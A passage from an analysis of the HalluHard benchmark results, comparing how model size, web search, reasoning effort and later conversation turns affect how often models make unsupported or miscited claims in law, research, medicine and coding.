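| Change | Before | After | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 | 85.1% | 71.8% | −24.5 | −5.8 | −2.5 | −20.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 60.0% | −22.3 | −8.9 | −10.1 | −36.8 |
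| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 58.8% | −6.4 | −11.7 | −20.1 | −13.5 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.2-thinking | 58.8% | 53.8% | −12.9 | −4.1 | +1.3 | −4.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 53.8% | 38.2% | +2.1 | −22.7 | −25.2 | −16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 60.0% | 30.2% | −11.8 | −54.4 | −56.4 | +3.3 |

On average, adding search to GPT-5.2-thinking helped slightly more than moving from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, and search halved Opus's failure rate. Moving to a larger model helped most in law and coding, while search helped most in research and medicine. This is probably because many training documents discuss leading cases and popular programming libraries, while the details of a little-cited paper may appear only in the paper itself. GPT-5 still failed on more than 90% of the research and medical claims, so increasing model size had barely begun to help in those fields.

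The size comparison is imperfect because the parameter counts are not public and the models in each family differ in more than size. For example, GPT-5's training data ends four months later than GPT-5-nano's. The average gain from GPT-5 to the newer GPT-5.2 was also almost as large as the gain from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, and it is not known whether GPT-5.2 has a different parameter count from GPT-5.

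The experiment also doesn't compare a small model with search against a large one without it, which is the comparison most relevant to the dispute. Fan and colleagues tested search with only two models, both among the strongest of late 2025. They left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links it returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search. The results do show that a strong model still depends on search to support its claims. Without search, the best average rate of any model was 53.8%.

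Good models still differ on this task when they can search, whereas search made them nearly equal on short questions. GPT-5.2-thinking was 6 points ahead of Opus without search but 8 points behind with it. HalluHard's website gives both models a rate of about 30% with search, which is accurate only for Opus.

Extra reasoning had a less consistent effect. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no extra reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better on average than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues point out that more reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more citations, which gives more chances for error.

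### Where search did not help

Search raised GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in law from 33.5% to 35.6%. The increase could easily be due to chance, since changing the reasoning effort moved the rate by more. It is still surprising that search didn't help in law, when the same model improved by more than 20 points in research and medicine. Many of the legal questions are about established rules or come from bar exams. One is whether a witness may testify that a defendant said, the night before an alleged assault, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. That rule of evidence probably appears many times in a strong model's training data. On well-established rules, GPT-4 likewise did better from memory than Westlaw's tool did with retrieval.

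Coding was the exception for Opus, where the share of responses with an invented element rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search. About two thirds of the increase came from Elixir, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. The rate did not change in R and rose by 2 to 3 points in Python and Scala. With 150 responses per language, chance could explain the rise in Elixir too. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in coding fell by half with search, from 32.2% to 15.8%, with improvements in all four languages. The increase for Opus therefore does not reflect a general problem with looking up code.

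### Missing sources and unsupportive sources

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues published separate rates for the two checks. The rates overlap because the judge is instructed to fail a claim's content whenever the source does not exist as cited. A claim counts as unsupported if it fails either check, so subtracting the first column from the third gives the share of claims whose source existed as cited but did not support them.

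| Model | Source missing or miscited | Content not supported | Either failure | Real source, no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the missing and miscited sources for both models. For Opus, it also cut content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%, a drop of 54 percentage points, compared with 32 for missing sources. The Decoder writes that content failures fell much less than missing sources did, which is true only in relative terms.

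The last column shows that search halved the share of Opus's claims that cited a real source without support. That share hardly changed for GPT-5.2-thinking, so nearly all of its improvement came from citing sources that exist. This comparison slightly understates GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement, because with search many more of its claims had a real source and could then fail the second check. Among claims with a real source, the share without support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

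The kind of source may explain part of the difference. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited many more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A model that has seen only an abstract can name the right paper but has to guess at its details. If this is the main cause, a search tool that opens PDFs would reduce the failures without changing the model's parameters.

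It also means Opus's lower rate is not purely an advantage. HalluHard checks whether a source supports a claim, not whether it is the best source. An encyclopedia article can fully support a general statement about a statistical method, but a scientist would usually prefer the original paper.

A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder for a reader to spot than an invented source, just as a misread court opinion is harder to spot than an invented case. At the rates in the table, a research answer with five cited claims would contain on average about one and a half unsupported claims if it came from Opus with search, and about two and a half if it came from GPT-5.2-thinking.

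### Later turns and little-known facts

In law, research and medicine, the rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model's own earlier mistakes, which remain in its input. On research questions, models repeated between 4% and 20% of their incorrect first-turn references later in the conversation, from 10 of 256 for Opus to 34 of 166 for GPT-5.2 without extra reasoning.

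Repetition probably isn't the whole explanation, because even GPT-5.2 repeated only a fifth of its wrong references. The follow-up questions may be harder. The prompt for the legal follow-ups requires a specific question focused on precedents, and answering a specific question depends on rarer facts. The rates fell in coding, where follow-ups tended to narrow the task to fixing one function. Each follow-up is also based on what the model wrote before, so different models get different second and third questions.

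A separate experiment used 350 short questions to find out when models guess. Some were about real but obscure things, such as the identifier of a medical paper with six citations or the dimensions of a painting in a local gallery. Others were about things the researchers had invented, including a glaciated peak called Mount Everbriar and a paper on "thermoelastic metamaterials". The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items than on the obscure ones, which they more often answered falsely. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because an obscure item, unlike an invented one, leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make an answer seem possible. This fits OpenAI's suggestion that a little knowledge makes it harder for a model to judge when to abstain.

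Extra reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more often, especially on obscure items, but made DeepSeek's model abstain less often. These models had no search tool, so the experiment does not show whether they would have looked up the obscure facts or, as Jackson and colleagues warn, failed to search when they needed to.
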